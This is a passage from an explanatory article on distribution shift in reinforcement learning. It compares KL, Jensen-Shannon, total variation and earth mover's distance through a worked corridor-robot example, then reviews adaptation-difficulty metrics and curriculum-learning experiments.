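# Measuring the shift between environments with KL, Jensen-Shannon and earth mover's distance, and predicting how hard adaptation will be

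## Training environments, changed environments and the difficulty of adapting

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, acts on its surroundings, receives rewards and learns by trial and error to collect more of them. Most methods assume that the surroundings behave the same way after training as during it, but in practice this assumption often fails. Engineers train robots in simulators and then run them on real floors. Warehouse layouts change, motors wear out, and the users of a recommender system change their tastes. The agent has then learned in the training environment (P) but must work in the changed environment (Q). Any difference between the probabilities in P and those in Q is a distribution shift.

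Before deploying such an agent, people want to know how much trouble a shift will cause. One way to predict this is to measure the difference between P and Q with a single number, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the earth mover's distance. A number that predicts the initial drop in performance well may still predict the recovery poorly. An agent can fail completely on the day of the change and recover within the hour, or it can lose a little performance and never regain it.

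### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition distribution P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. The standard model also assumes that transitions and rewards stay the same over time. A changed environment violates this second assumption, and the simplest way to describe the change is with two decision processes, one for the environment before the change and one for after.

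A policy π is the rule by which the agent chooses: π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards usually counting less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. In tasks that come to an end it may equal 1, so that all rewards count alike. The value function V(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows π. It obeys a recursion:

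V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

The recursion multiplies each transition probability by the value of the state it leads to, so the effect of a change in the environment depends on which states probability moves between as well as how much moves. Moving probability between two states of equal value has no effect, while moving the same amount between a good state and a disastrous one has a large effect. The average of V over the starting states is the policy's expected return, written J(π; P) in training and J(π; Q) after the change.

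For example, suppose a robot stands in a long corridor with its goal 9 cells ahead. The states are the cells, and there are two commands, "forward" and "back". In training, "forward" moves the robot one cell towards the goal with probability 0.9 and leaves it in place with probability 0.1. "Back" moves it one cell away from the goal with the same probabilities. Each step gives a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and the episode ends at the goal, so the return is minus the number of steps. The best policy is always to command "forward". Each cell then takes 1/0.9 steps on average, so the nine cells take 10 steps on average and the expected return is −10. The corridor can change in three ways.

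- Change A: "forward" succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the robot in place.
- Change B: "forward" moves the robot one cell on with probability 0.6, leaves it in place with 0.1, and throws it back k cells with 0.3, where k is a whole number of at least 1.
- Change C: the two commands swap, so that "forward" does what "back" did and the reverse.

Under Changes A and B, "back" works as before and never brings the robot nearer the goal, so "forward" remains the only useful command. Under Change C, the old policy sends the robot steadily the wrong way.

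Changes of this sort have ordinary causes. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) give the battery as an example in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the differences between simulators and the real world. A motor's torque scales with the battery's voltage, which drops under load and varies with the battery's age, and simulators rarely model any of this. A robot with a worn battery could well experience something like Change A.

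### What can change

The robot in the corridor knows which cell it is in. Real agents usually have to work from sensor readings, so the model also needs an observation mechanism p(o | s), which gives the probability of each reading o in state s. A decision process with such a mechanism is partially observable, and the agent may have to combine the current reading with what it remembers.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, use this fuller model to list what can differ. They factor the joint distribution of one step of interaction (state, observation, action, next state and reward) into five mechanisms. The distribution of starting states can change, as when the robot begins 20 cells from the goal. The observation mechanism can change, as when the robot's position sensor reads one cell too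 high. The implementation of the policy can change, as when the policy still selects "forward" but a faulty controller sometimes carries out a different action. The transitions and the rewards can also change. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, similarly sort the gaps between simulator and reality into observation, action, transition and reward gaps. They count delay as an action gap because commands take effect immediately in most simulators but not in real machinery.

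The class a change belongs to depends partly on what counts as the action. Change C is a change of transitions if the action is the command, and a fault of implementation if the action is the movement that the policy intended. A log of commands and positions would look the same either way. Wibowo and colleagues leave finding an unknown source from such data to future research. They also point out that logs can differ even when no mechanism has changed, because an agent that improves its policy visits different states than before.

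Other classifications fit other agents. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, test agents built on language models in 18 simulated applications with 26 unannounced changes. They distinguish changes of rules, structure (where resources lie and how they relate), permissions, available resources and the tools that can complete an operation, as well as mixtures of these. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, had earlier proposed describing an environment by its space, structures, processes and constraints, and changes as transformations of these elements. Langley also suggested using the number of changes made at once as an experimental variable, which comes close to a measure of size, and likened it to the distance between the old task and the new. This measure is crude, because changes A and B each alter one command and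 so count as equally large, even if k is 50.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, a doctoral thesis (Balloch, 2024), classifies changes by their effect on the best solutions. A barrier makes them longer, a shortcut makes them shorter, and a delta changes them without changing their length. A door that now needs two keys is a barrier, a door that no longer needs a key is a shortcut, and a door that needs a different key is a delta. Changes A and B are barriers, and Change C is a delta. The thesis also borrows the term "nuisance novelty" for a change that leaves the optimal solution as it was. Taken literally, this definition also covers Change A, because the best policy is the same but slower, so the agent earns less reward even though it has nothing new to learn.

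### The difference between environments and the difference in performance

Aljalbout and colleagues keep two quantities apart that informal talk tends to merge. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. The performance gap is the difference between what a given policy achieves in each. With the simulator as P and the real world as Q, the part of the reality gap that concerns transitions is

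dynamics gap = average of D( P(· | s, a) ‖ Q(· | s, a) ) over the states and actions met in Q,

where D is any measure of how much two distributions differ. A perception gap compares the two observation mechanisms in the same way. The performance gap is

|J(π; P) − J(π; Q)|.

The dynamics gap can be large while the performance gap is zero. Under Changes A and B, a robot that always commands "back" behaves exactly as it did in training, because it never uses the altered command. Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that engineers need not remove the reality gap to achieve successful transfer, provided that the policy is robust to the differences that remain. The same robot also shows a weakness of the performance gap as a target, since its gap is zero but it never reaches the goal. A small performance gap is useful only if the policy already performed well in training.

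Because the formula takes an absolute value, a policy that does better after the change also shows a gap. Da and colleagues instead define the gap with its sign, as performance in the simulator minus performance in reality, and allow any performance metric that is applied the same way in both. The performance drop, J(π; P) − J(π; Q), is also signed, and is measured by running the old policy π without any relearning.

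*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) also separates the dissimilarity of two worlds from its consequences for the agent, but it measures the consequences against a different baseline. The paper applies the distinction to CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. To compute the dissimilarity, Boult and colleagues take the states that occur in the second world and apply to each the action of an agent that is optimal for the first. They then average the squared difference between the observations that would follow under each world's physics. They measure the consequences by regret, the extra loss from the agent's action compared with the best action available in the changed world. The baseline for regret is therefore what is possible after the change, rather than what was normal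 before it, as in the performance drop.

Both matter to a forecast, and for a whole episode a simple identity connects them. Let M be the highest expected return that any policy achieves in the changed environment. Then

J(π; P) − J(π; Q) = [ J(π; P) − M ] + [ M − J(π; Q) ].

The left-hand side is the performance drop. J(π; P) − M is the part that relearning cannot recover, and M − J(π; Q) is the part that it could. Under Change A the robot needs 9/0.6 = 15 steps on average, which is the best any policy can do, so relearning cannot recover any of the drop of 5. Under Change C a policy that commands "back" reaches the goal in 10 steps as before, so relearning could recover the entire drop. The size of the drop alone doesn't show which of these situations the agent is in.

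### Five measures of adaptation difficulty

Measures of performance after the change come mostly from research on transfer learning, which studies how experience with one task helps with another. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) describes the measures that later authors have adapted. The jumpstart is the advantage that transferred knowledge gives over an untrained policy at the start of the new task. Asymptotic performance is the level that the learner finally reaches. Total reward is the area under the learning curve, and time to threshold is the learning time needed to reach a level fixed in advance.

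Taylor and Stone found drawbacks in all of these. The jumpstart doesn't measure the learning that follows. Convergence can be hard to recognise and can take prohibitively long. Total reward depends on the length of the experiment, because a slow learner that ends slightly higher will overtake a fast one if the run goes on long enough. The choice of threshold is partly arbitrary. They also discuss a transfer ratio, the area gained through transfer divided by the area without it. If the area is 1000 with transfer and 500 without, the ratio is 1.0. Adding a constant bonus to every episode would lower the ratio without changing the learning. They advised reporting several measures together.

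Balloch's thesis adapts the scheme to sudden change. Resilience is a performance drop, calculated as the best performance before the change minus the performance after it without adaptation. Adaptive efficiency is the number of environment steps the agent takes to reach 95 per cent of its maximum performance on the new task. A combined score, the transfer area under the curve, averages the final performance on the old task with the mean performance during relearning, so that an agent gains no advantage from having been poor at the old task. The figures for adaptive efficiency include only runs that converged on both tasks, so a method that adapts quickly in half its runs and never in the rest can look excellent.

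The choice of reference level can reverse the conclusion about how quickly an agent adapts. *Tracking Drift* (2026) defines recovery time as the number of steps from the change until performance first returns to its pre-change level. Under Change A, performance never returns to that level, but by the definition in Balloch's thesis the same robot needs no steps to adapt, because its old policy is already the best. To measure the reward lost in the meantime, *Tracking Drift* compares the area under the learning curve with the area the same method achieves when nothing changes, so this measure also includes losses the agent could not have avoided.

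Changes A and C come out as follows for a robot that starts from the policy "always forward".

| Quantity | Change A | Change C |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | 5 steps per episode | unlimited: the robot never reaches the goal |
| Jumpstart over a random policy | positive | negative: the robot heads away from the goal |
| Steps until performance converges | none | depends on the learner |
| Reward lost meanwhile | 5 per episode for ever against the old level; none against the best possible | heavy until the learner exchanges the commands, then none |
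| Final level (expected return) | −15 | −10, as in training |

The entry "depends on the learner" is a serious obstacle to forecasting. After Change C, an agent that models what each command does has two entries to correct, whereas an agent that has stored a preferred command for every cell must revise its preferences cell by cell. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports a contrast of this kind between a learner called Disco and A2C, a standard algorithm. When the observations were reversed, Disco finished with a normalised score of 0.992 and A2C with 0.326; when the sign of the reward was reversed, both finished close to 1. Both learners faced the same pair of environments, so no number computed from the environments alone could have predicted both results of the observation reversal. Wibowo and colleagues also found, in experiments with three algorithms in small grid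 worlds, that the ranking of the algorithms varied with the mechanism that had changed.

An agent that makes more of the necessary corrections at first may also not finish correcting its notes any sooner. Huang and colleagues scored how many of these corrections an agent had saved in its notes after the first task that a change affected, and how soon its notes were completely right again. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a clear lead on immediate corrections, scoring 32.44 out of 100 against 24.73 for GPT-6.1 Sol, but their scores for speed of full recovery were nearly equal, at 63.41 and 64.62. The scores cover only saved notes, which are one ingredient of performance, and each model went through each environment once, so small differences mean little.

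Researchers thus have several measures of how a change affects the agent, but far fewer of the size of the change itself. Balloch acknowledges that the thesis's barriers, shortcuts and deltas are qualitative, and lists a more precise account of "how and how much environments change" as the first task for future work. Without one, Balloch argues, an agent cannot use the character of a change to improve its own adaptation. The formula for the dynamics gap includes such a quantity, D, but Aljalbout and colleagues leave open which measure to use for it.

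## Calculating the three measures and choosing between them

Calculating the dynamics gap requires a measure D of how much two distributions P and Q differ, and the common measures can rank the same changes in different orders. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) and Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergences compare the probabilities that P and Q give to each outcome. The earth mover's distance (EMD) also depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Total variation is simpler than all three and is related to both approaches.

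The robot in the corridor is simple enough for working out all four by hand. A single "forward" command can have these results:

| Movement | Training (P) | Change A | Change B | Change C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell forward | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| None | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Backward | 0 | 0 | 0.3 (k cells) | 0.9 (one cell) |

The command "back" works as before under Changes A and B, so every measure gives 0 for it. Under Change C, its values match those for "forward". An average over commands therefore depends on how often the agent uses each one.

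### KL divergence

The KL divergence is the expected log ratio of two probabilities under the first distribution:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) · ln[ P(x) / Q(x) ]

Outcomes with P(x) = 0 contribute nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts nats to bits. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For Change A,

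KL(P‖Q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226 nats.

With the roles exchanged,

KL(Q‖P) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.243 + 0.555 = 0.311 nats.

The two directions of KL differ because they average over different data. Suppose an engineer has a recording of the robot's movements and wants to know whether it was made before or after the change. For each movement, the engineer can divide its probability under the first distribution named by its probability under the second. KL is the average logarithm of this ratio when the movements come from the first distribution. These logarithms add up over independent movements, so twenty movements recorded in training give an average of 20 × 0.226 = 4.5 nats of evidence for P, or odds of about 92 to 1. Twenty movements recorded after the change give an average of 6.2 nats of evidence for Q, or odds of about 500 to 1.

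Under Change B, KL(P‖Q) is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.365 nats. The reverse, KL(Q‖P), is infinite because it contains the term 0.3 ln(0.3/0). A single throw backward proves the environment has changed, because "forward" never has this result in training. Training data contain no such throws, so they provide evidence against Q only gradually. Under Change C, KL is infinite in both directions, because moving forward has become impossible and moving backward was impossible before.

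If KL(Q‖P) is infinite, the agent can now meet an outcome that was impossible in training. If KL(P‖Q) is infinite, an outcome that was possible in training no longer is. (With infinitely many possible outcomes, either direction can also be infinite without any such change, but this is rare in practice.) The dynamics gap puts P first, so if it were measured with KL, it would be finite under Change B and would not reveal the new outcome. The sum of the two directions, the Jeffreys divergence, is symmetric but infinite whenever either direction is. An infinite value also doesn't show how large the shift is, since KL(Q‖P) is infinite whether a throw happens three times in ten commands or once in a million.

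KL is not a distance in the mathematical sense, because it is asymmetric and because the divergences of two successive changes can add up to less than the divergence between the start and the end. Suppose the success rate of "forward" falls from 0.9 to 0.75 and then to 0.6 as the battery ages. The KL divergences of the two stages are 0.072 and 0.050, which add up to 0.122, but comparing 0.9 directly with 0.6 gives 0.226. An engineer who measured each stage separately and added the results would therefore report only about half of the overall divergence.

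### JS divergence and total variation

The JS divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with their equal mixture, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

For Change A, the mixture M assigns probability 0.75 to moving forward and 0.25 to staying in place. KL(P‖M) is 0.072 and KL(Q‖M) is 0.054, so JS, their average, is 0.063 nats. For Change B, the two divergences are 0.164 and 0.074, so JS is 0.119. For Change C, both are 0.9 ln 2, so JS is 0.624.

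The mixture always gives an outcome at least half the probability that P or Q gives it, so neither ratio inside the logarithms can exceed 2. JS therefore never exceeds ln 2, and it reaches this maximum when P and Q have no outcome in common. If someone tosses a fair coin to choose between P and Q, draws an outcome from the chosen distribution, and shows only the outcome, JS is the information that the outcome provides about the toss. It equals ln 2 when the outcome always reveals how the coin landed. Under Change C, nine outcomes in ten reveal this and the tenth (no movement) provides no information about it, so JS is exactly nine tenths of its maximum.

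The square root of JS is a true metric, meaning it is symmetric, is zero only for identical distributions and obeys the triangle inequality. Authors report either JS or its square root, using either natural or base-2 logarithms. For Change A, JS is 0.063 in nats and 0.091 in bits, and the square roots are 0.252 and 0.302. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which of these four conventions each one follows.

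Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event E:

TV(P, Q) = max over E of |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

For Changes A and B, the event whose probability differs most is "the robot moves forward", and the total variation is 0.3. For Change C, the total variation is 0.9. Total variation is the largest error a person could make about the probability of any event by assuming that nothing has changed. If it is 0.02 for one step of a warehouse robot, the probability of a collision in that step cannot have risen by more than two percentage points.

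Pinsker's inequality connects total variation with KL:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P‖Q) / 2 )

For Change A the bound is 0.336 and the true total variation is 0.3. Because total variation never exceeds 1, the inequality is uninformative once KL reaches 2. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), still gives a bound below 1 there, such as 0.93 at KL = 2. A small total variation does not guarantee a small KL. If the only change were a backward throw with probability 0.001, total variation would be 0.001 but KL(Q‖P) would be infinite. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* reviews ten such measures and collects many inequalities of this kind, which had been scattered through the literature.

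### Earth mover's distance

The earth mover's distance treats P as a pile of earth and Q as the shape that the pile must take. It is the least amount of probability times distance that the work requires:

EMD(P, Q) = min over f of Σ f(x, y) · d(x, y)

Here f(x, y) is the amount of probability moved from outcome x to outcome y, and d(x, y) is the ground distance between them. The amounts leaving each x must total P(x), and the amounts arriving at each y must total Q(y). Probability that stays where it is adds nothing to the earth mover's distance.

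In the corridor, the ground distance is the number of cells between two outcomes. Change A moves 0.3 of the probability from "one cell forward" to "none", a distance of one cell, so the EMD is 0.3 cells. Change B moves 0.3 from one cell forward to k cells backward, so the EMD is 0.3(1 + k) cells. Change C moves 0.9 of the probability two cells, so the EMD is 1.8 cells.

| Measure | Change A | Change B, k = 1 | Change B, k = 5 | Change C |
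|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q), nats | 0.226 | 0.365 | 0.365 | infinite |
| KL(Q‖P), nats | 0.311 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| JS, nats | 0.063 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.624 |
| Total variation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| EMD, cells | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The two columns for Change B show the main difference between the measures. KL, JS and total variation are the same for every k because their formulas use only the probabilities of the outcomes, not their locations. But the robot's progress depends heavily on k. On average, it advances 0.3 cells per command when k is 1 and moves back 0.9 cells when k is 5.

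EMD can also be the same for two changes that are not equally hard to adapt to. It is 1.8 for both Change B with k = 5 and Change C, and in both cases the robot loses 0.9 cells per "forward" command on average. Under Change C the robot can use "back" instead, but under Change B no command brings it nearer the goal on average. JS differs between the two changes, but it is larger for Change C, which the robot can fully overcome.

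When outcomes vary continuously, the sums become integrals, and KL can then depend on distance. Suppose a robot's stopping point follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the change moves its centre by Δ without altering its spread. Then KL is Δ²/(2σ²) and EMD is Δ. If the robot stops half a metre short, EMD is 0.5 metres whatever the spread, but KL is 12.5 nats for σ = 0.1 metres and 0.5 nats for σ = 0.5 metres. KL measures the displacement relative to the noise, so it grows without limit as the noise shrinks. This is a problem for deterministic simulators, in which each action has exactly one result. If the simulated robot moves exactly 1 metre and the real one exactly 0.99 metres, KL is infinite, JS is at its ceiling of ln 2 and total variation is 1, but EMD is one centimetre.

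*Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives two examples in which EMD and total variation disagree sharply. In the first, a quantity is always 0 under one distribution, while under the other it is n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. As n grows, total variation falls towards zero, but EMD stays at 1 because the distance grows as fast as the probability shrinks. The second example compares a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 with one whose density has n ripples. Total variation stays at about 0.32 however many ripples there are, but EMD falls from 0.16 for one ripple to 0.0016 for a hundred. Rare events with distant outcomes can therefore have a large effect on EMD and almost none on total variation, while fine rearrangements of probability mainly affect total variation.

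### The dual form and its connection to value

EMD has a second definition, which always gives the same number:

EMD(P, Q) = max over g of [ average of g under P − average of g under Q ]

In this dual form, g can be any score for outcomes, as long as the scores of two outcomes never differ by more than the ground distance between them. In the corridor, the score can change by at most 1 per cell. The distance moved towards the goal meets this condition. Its average is 0.9 in training, 0.6 under Change A and −0.9 under Change C. The differences from training are 0.3 and 1.8, which are the EMD values found earlier.

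In reinforcement learning, the value function already scores outcomes. In the training corridor, each cell closer to the goal raises the value by 1/0.9 = 1.11 steps. The expected value of the next state can therefore fall by at most 1.11 × EMD, which is 0.33 steps for Change A and 2 steps for Change C. This bound applies to a single command and uses the values learned in training, so it does not by itself bound the loss over a whole episode.

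The bound is useful only where value varies smoothly. If the robot works beside a stairwell, two neighbouring cells may differ in value by 1,000 steps. The bound then multiplies EMD by a slope of 1,000 per cell, so even a small EMD gives a very weak guarantee. Total variation works better here, because the expected value of the next state can fall by at most total variation times the gap between the best and worst values, however abruptly value changes.

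The dual form also explains how the measures are related. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) presents both EMD and total variation as the largest difference in average score over a set of allowed scores. EMD allows scores with limited slope, while total variation allows scores that are 1 inside some event and 0 outside it. Both are integral probability metrics. KL and JS belong to another family, the f-divergences, which average some function of the ratio P(x)/Q(x). *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) cites earlier proofs that total variation is the only measure in both families. Total variation also equals EMD when the distance between any two different outcomes is 1.

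Total variation also gives quick limits on EMD. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) states that EMD is at least total variation times the smallest distance between different outcomes, and at most total variation times the largest. For Change B with k = 5, the distances run from 1 to 6 cells, so a total variation of 0.3 puts EMD between 0.3 and 1.8. The actual EMD is 1.8, the upper limit, because all the probability that moves goes the full 6 cells.

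### Choosing the ground distance

The formula for EMD takes the ground distance as given, so any fault in that distance carries over to EMD. When outcomes have only one feature, changing the unit doesn't affect how EMD ranks the changes. If a cell is 50 centimetres long, the EMD for Change A is 15 centimetres instead of 0.3 cells, and the EMD for every other change in the corridor is multiplied by the same factor.

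With two features, changing the units of one can reverse EMD's ranking of two changes. Suppose a robot's state consists of its position in metres and its heading in degrees, and each command has only one possible result in training. After the first change, the robot stops 0.5 metres short with probability 0.3. After the second, its heading is off by 10 degrees with probability 0.3. Using straight-line distance on the two numbers, the EMDs are 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the second change looks twenty times larger. If the engineer records heading in radians, 10 degrees becomes about 0.175 and the second EMD falls to about 0.05, a third of the first. Total variation is 0.3 for both changes in either unit, and KL and JS don't depend on the units either.

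A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation in the training data. This removes the units, but the result then depends on how much each feature varied in training. If the standard deviations were 2 metres for position and half a degree for heading, the two EMDs become 0.075 and 6, and the heading error looks 80 times larger. That may be sensible if the policy has never had to correct heading errors, but it is little help in judging whether 10 degrees matters for the task. A more direct approach is to convert both features to a quantity the task depends on, such as the time the robot needs to correct each error.

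Camera images make the problem harder, because the distance between pixel values can be larger for a harmless change in lighting than for an obstacle in the robot's path. For example, if slightly brighter lights raise every pixel by 0.05 in a 100 by 100 greyscale image with brightness between 0 and 1, the straight-line distance between the old and new images is 5. If a small obstacle instead changes each pixel in a 5 by 5 patch by 0.8, the distance is 4.

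Engineers can instead measure distance in a learned representation, the shorter list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image. The representation may leave out lighting, but it may also leave out something that has only now become important. If the colour of the floor markings didn't affect rewards in training, images with yellow and red markings may have almost the same representation. The distance between them will then be close to zero, even if red now marks a closed aisle.

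Straight-line distance also fails where there are walls. Two points on opposite sides of a thin wall may be 10 centimetres apart on the map, but the robot may have to travel 20 metres between them. In one set of experiments, this error determined whether an agent learned anything.

### Evidence from training curricula

Those experiments come from work on curricula, in which an agent learns a series of tasks that progresses from easy ones to the difficult target tasks it must master. If each task is a maze with a particular goal position, for example, a curriculum is a series of distributions over goal positions. To build the intermediate stages, a designer needs a measure that determines which distributions lie between the easy tasks and the target tasks. These distributions range over whole tasks instead of next states, but the designer faces the same choice between measures.

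*On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2023) examines interpolation between two task distributions, P and Q, using KL. Without other constraints, each intermediate distribution is proportional to P^α · Q^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1. When P and Q are normal distributions, the curriculum moves gradually from one to the other. When they are uniform over separate regions, probability decreases in one region and increases in the other, with hardly any on the tasks in between.

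The corridor's starting positions illustrate this. Suppose the easy tasks start 1 or 2 cells from the goal, the target tasks start 9 or 10 cells away, and each distribution gives the other eight cells a probability of 0.001 each so that KL stays finite. Halfway through the KL interpolation, the four cells at the two ends hold 94 per cent of the probability and the six in between hold 6 per cent, so the agent would go directly from very short journeys to very long ones. With the 2-Wasserstein distance, which Klink and colleagues prefer, nearly all the starting positions at the halfway stage are 5 or 6 cells from the goal.

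The 2-Wasserstein distance squares each ground distance before averaging and takes the square root of the result, so long moves count for more than they do in EMD. It is 3.13 cells for Change B with k = 5 and 1.84 for Change C, although their EMDs are equal. The squaring also affects which distributions qualify as a midpoint when interpolating between the easiest and hardest tasks. A plain mixture of the two qualifies under EMD, because moving half the probability the whole way gives the same distance as moving all of it halfway. Under 2-Wasserstein, moving half the probability the whole way gives a larger distance, so the mixture does not qualify.

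*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning using Optimal Transport via Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares such mixtures and other approaches with its own method, GRADIENT, which follows the Wasserstein path between easy and target tasks. In a maze where the tasks differed in starting position, GRADIENT reached a satisfactory return on the target tasks much sooner than the alternatives. An agent trained only on the target tasks learned nothing. Even choosing starting positions at random from the whole maze worked better than the mixtures.

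They compared GRADIENT with a method that uses KL in two experiments. In the first, a point had to pass through a gap in a wall, and the gap's position and width varied between tasks. Both the easy and the target tasks followed normal distributions. The two methods reached the same final performance, and both learned considerably faster than the other methods tested. In the second, a robot arm had to push a box to a goal, and the target goals lay along a half-circle, which no normal distribution fits well. GRADIENT learned faster and reached higher final performance, while many of the tasks the KL method chose were far from the half-circle.

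The second result is weaker evidence against KL than it seems. The KL method could work only with normal distributions, so Huang, Xu and colleagues had to fit one to the half-circle before training. The experiment therefore compared KL restricted to normal distributions with Wasserstein distance without that restriction. Klink and colleagues got a similar result when they gave the wall task two target gaps, one on the left and one on the right. The KL-based method, SPRL, converged on one gap, and its agent learned to pass only through that one. A normal distribution has only one peak, so this failure, too, may be due more to the restriction than to KL.

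Replacing KL with Wasserstein distance also did not fix SPRL. The method requires the agent's average performance over each stage to stay above a threshold, and a stage can meet this requirement by mixing tasks that are far too easy with tasks that are far too hard. Klink and colleagues found that this happened with either measure, so their method, CURROT, requires every task in a stage to meet the threshold. GRADIENT avoids the problem by following the Wasserstein path and using average performance only to decide how fast to advance.

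The effect of the ground distance is much clearer, because Klink and colleagues varied it while keeping the methods the same. They tested an agent in a maze on a 20-by-20 grid with a long wall. The agent received a reward only on reaching its goal, whose position differed between tasks. The table gives the average final return on the target tasks over 20 runs, for the versions of both methods without additional spreading of the tasks.

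| Ground distance between two goals | CURROT | GRADIENT |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path through the maze | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Difference in the best achievable return | 0 | 0.55 |
| Straight line | 0 | 0.01 |

With straight-line distance, neither method taught the agent the target tasks. Even when the curriculum had to spread over a wider range of tasks, neither method achieved a return above 0.03. The distance that compares returns is zero between two goals in different arms of the maze if they are equally hard to reach, even though the agent needs different actions to reach them. CURROT failed completely with this distance, but its return rose to 0.45 when the curriculum had to spread over more tasks.

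Huang, Xu and colleagues had the same problem in a U-shaped maze, so they replaced straight-line distance with the difference in returns under the agent's current policy. They trained a network to represent each goal so that straight-line distance in the representation approximated this difference. Early in training, the agent's returns were a poor guide, and the planned path from easy to target tasks went through the wall. This did little harm because the first stages stayed close to the easy tasks, and the path improved as the agent learned. A forecaster can't count on that improvement, because a forecast has to use a distance available before relearning begins.

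Designers can sometimes construct a suitable distance by hand. For a task in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and pick up a box, Klink and colleagues wrote a formula for the distance between any two of 81,920 starting arrangements. If the door is open in one arrangement and closed in the other, the formula measures the distance by way of an intermediate arrangement in which the agent stands at the open door with the key. Using this formula, all 20 runs of both CURROT and GRADIENT produced an agent that performed well. To write the formula, its designers had to know beforehand what the key and the door were for, and they may not have such knowledge when an environment changes without warning.

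Huang, Xu and colleagues also proved a result that connects distance with performance. When the best policy for one stage of the curriculum is run on the next, its shortfall against the best policy for that next stage is at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the two stages. The shortfall is the part of a performance drop that relearning could recover. The proof assumes that the environment's rules are deterministic and that tasks differ only in where the agent starts, so it doesn't cover Changes A, B and C, which alter the rules. The constant also varies from problem to problem, and the theorem doesn't estimate how much training the agent needs to make up the shortfall.

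These experiments give better evidence about the ground distance than about the choice between KL and Wasserstein distance. Changing the ground distance alone reduced the return in the maze from about 0.6 to almost nothing, while the comparisons with KL changed other parts of the method too. The experiments also tested which series of tasks helps an agent learn, not whether the distance between two environments predicts how long adaptation takes. Choosing a ground distance therefore deserves at least as much care as deciding to use EMD.

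| Question | Suitable measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly will data recorded after the change reveal it? | KL(Q‖P) | Infinite if a single new outcome is possible, however rare |
| Has something that happened in training become impossible? | KL(P‖Q), infinite if so | Gives no warning of new outcomes |
| Which of several changes alters the probabilities most, when some outcomes are new? | JS, or its square root where the triangle inequality matters | Cannot rank changes that leave no overlap |
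| How much can the probability of one event, such as a collision, have risen? | Total variation | Takes no account of how far outcomes moved |
| How far have the outcomes moved? | EMD | Depends entirely on the ground distance |
| How much can the expected value of the next state have fallen? | EMD if value varies smoothly, total variation if it has sudden drops | Covers one step only |
| Which tasks lie between easy ones and a difficult target? | 2-Wasserstein distance, with a ground distance that respects walls and other obstacles | Does not ensure that the agent can manage each task |

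## Measuring a shift from recorded data

The formulas for KL, JS and EMD require the probabilities in P and Q, but an engineer usually has only two logs, one from the training environment and one from the changed environment. Each line of a log records a state, an action and the next state. The engineer has to choose which distributions to compare and then estimate the difference between them from a limited number of lines. Two logs from the same environment also differ by chance, so the engineer needs to check whether chance could explain the estimated difference.

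### Inputs and outcomes

Call the state and action the input, x, and the next state the outcome, y. A change in how often each input occurs is a covariate shift, and a change in the outcomes that follow a given input is a concept shift. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *NICO++*, a collection of images for testing classifiers, set out the chain rule that splits the KL divergence of the joint distribution into these two parts:

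KL( P(x, y) ‖ Q(x, y) ) = KL( P(x) ‖ Q(x) ) + average over x from P of KL( P(y | x) ‖ Q(y | x) )

The rule holds because P(x, y) is P(x) times P(y | x), so the log ratio of the joint probabilities is the log ratio for the input plus the log ratio for the outcome given the input. Averaging these two terms under P gives the input part and the outcome part.

Suppose a test program in the corridor commands "forward" and "back" equally often before and after Change A. The input is the command and the outcome is the movement. The input part is zero because the commands are as frequent as before, so comparing only the commands would miss the shift. The outcome part is ½ × 0.226 + ½ × 0 = 0.113 nats.

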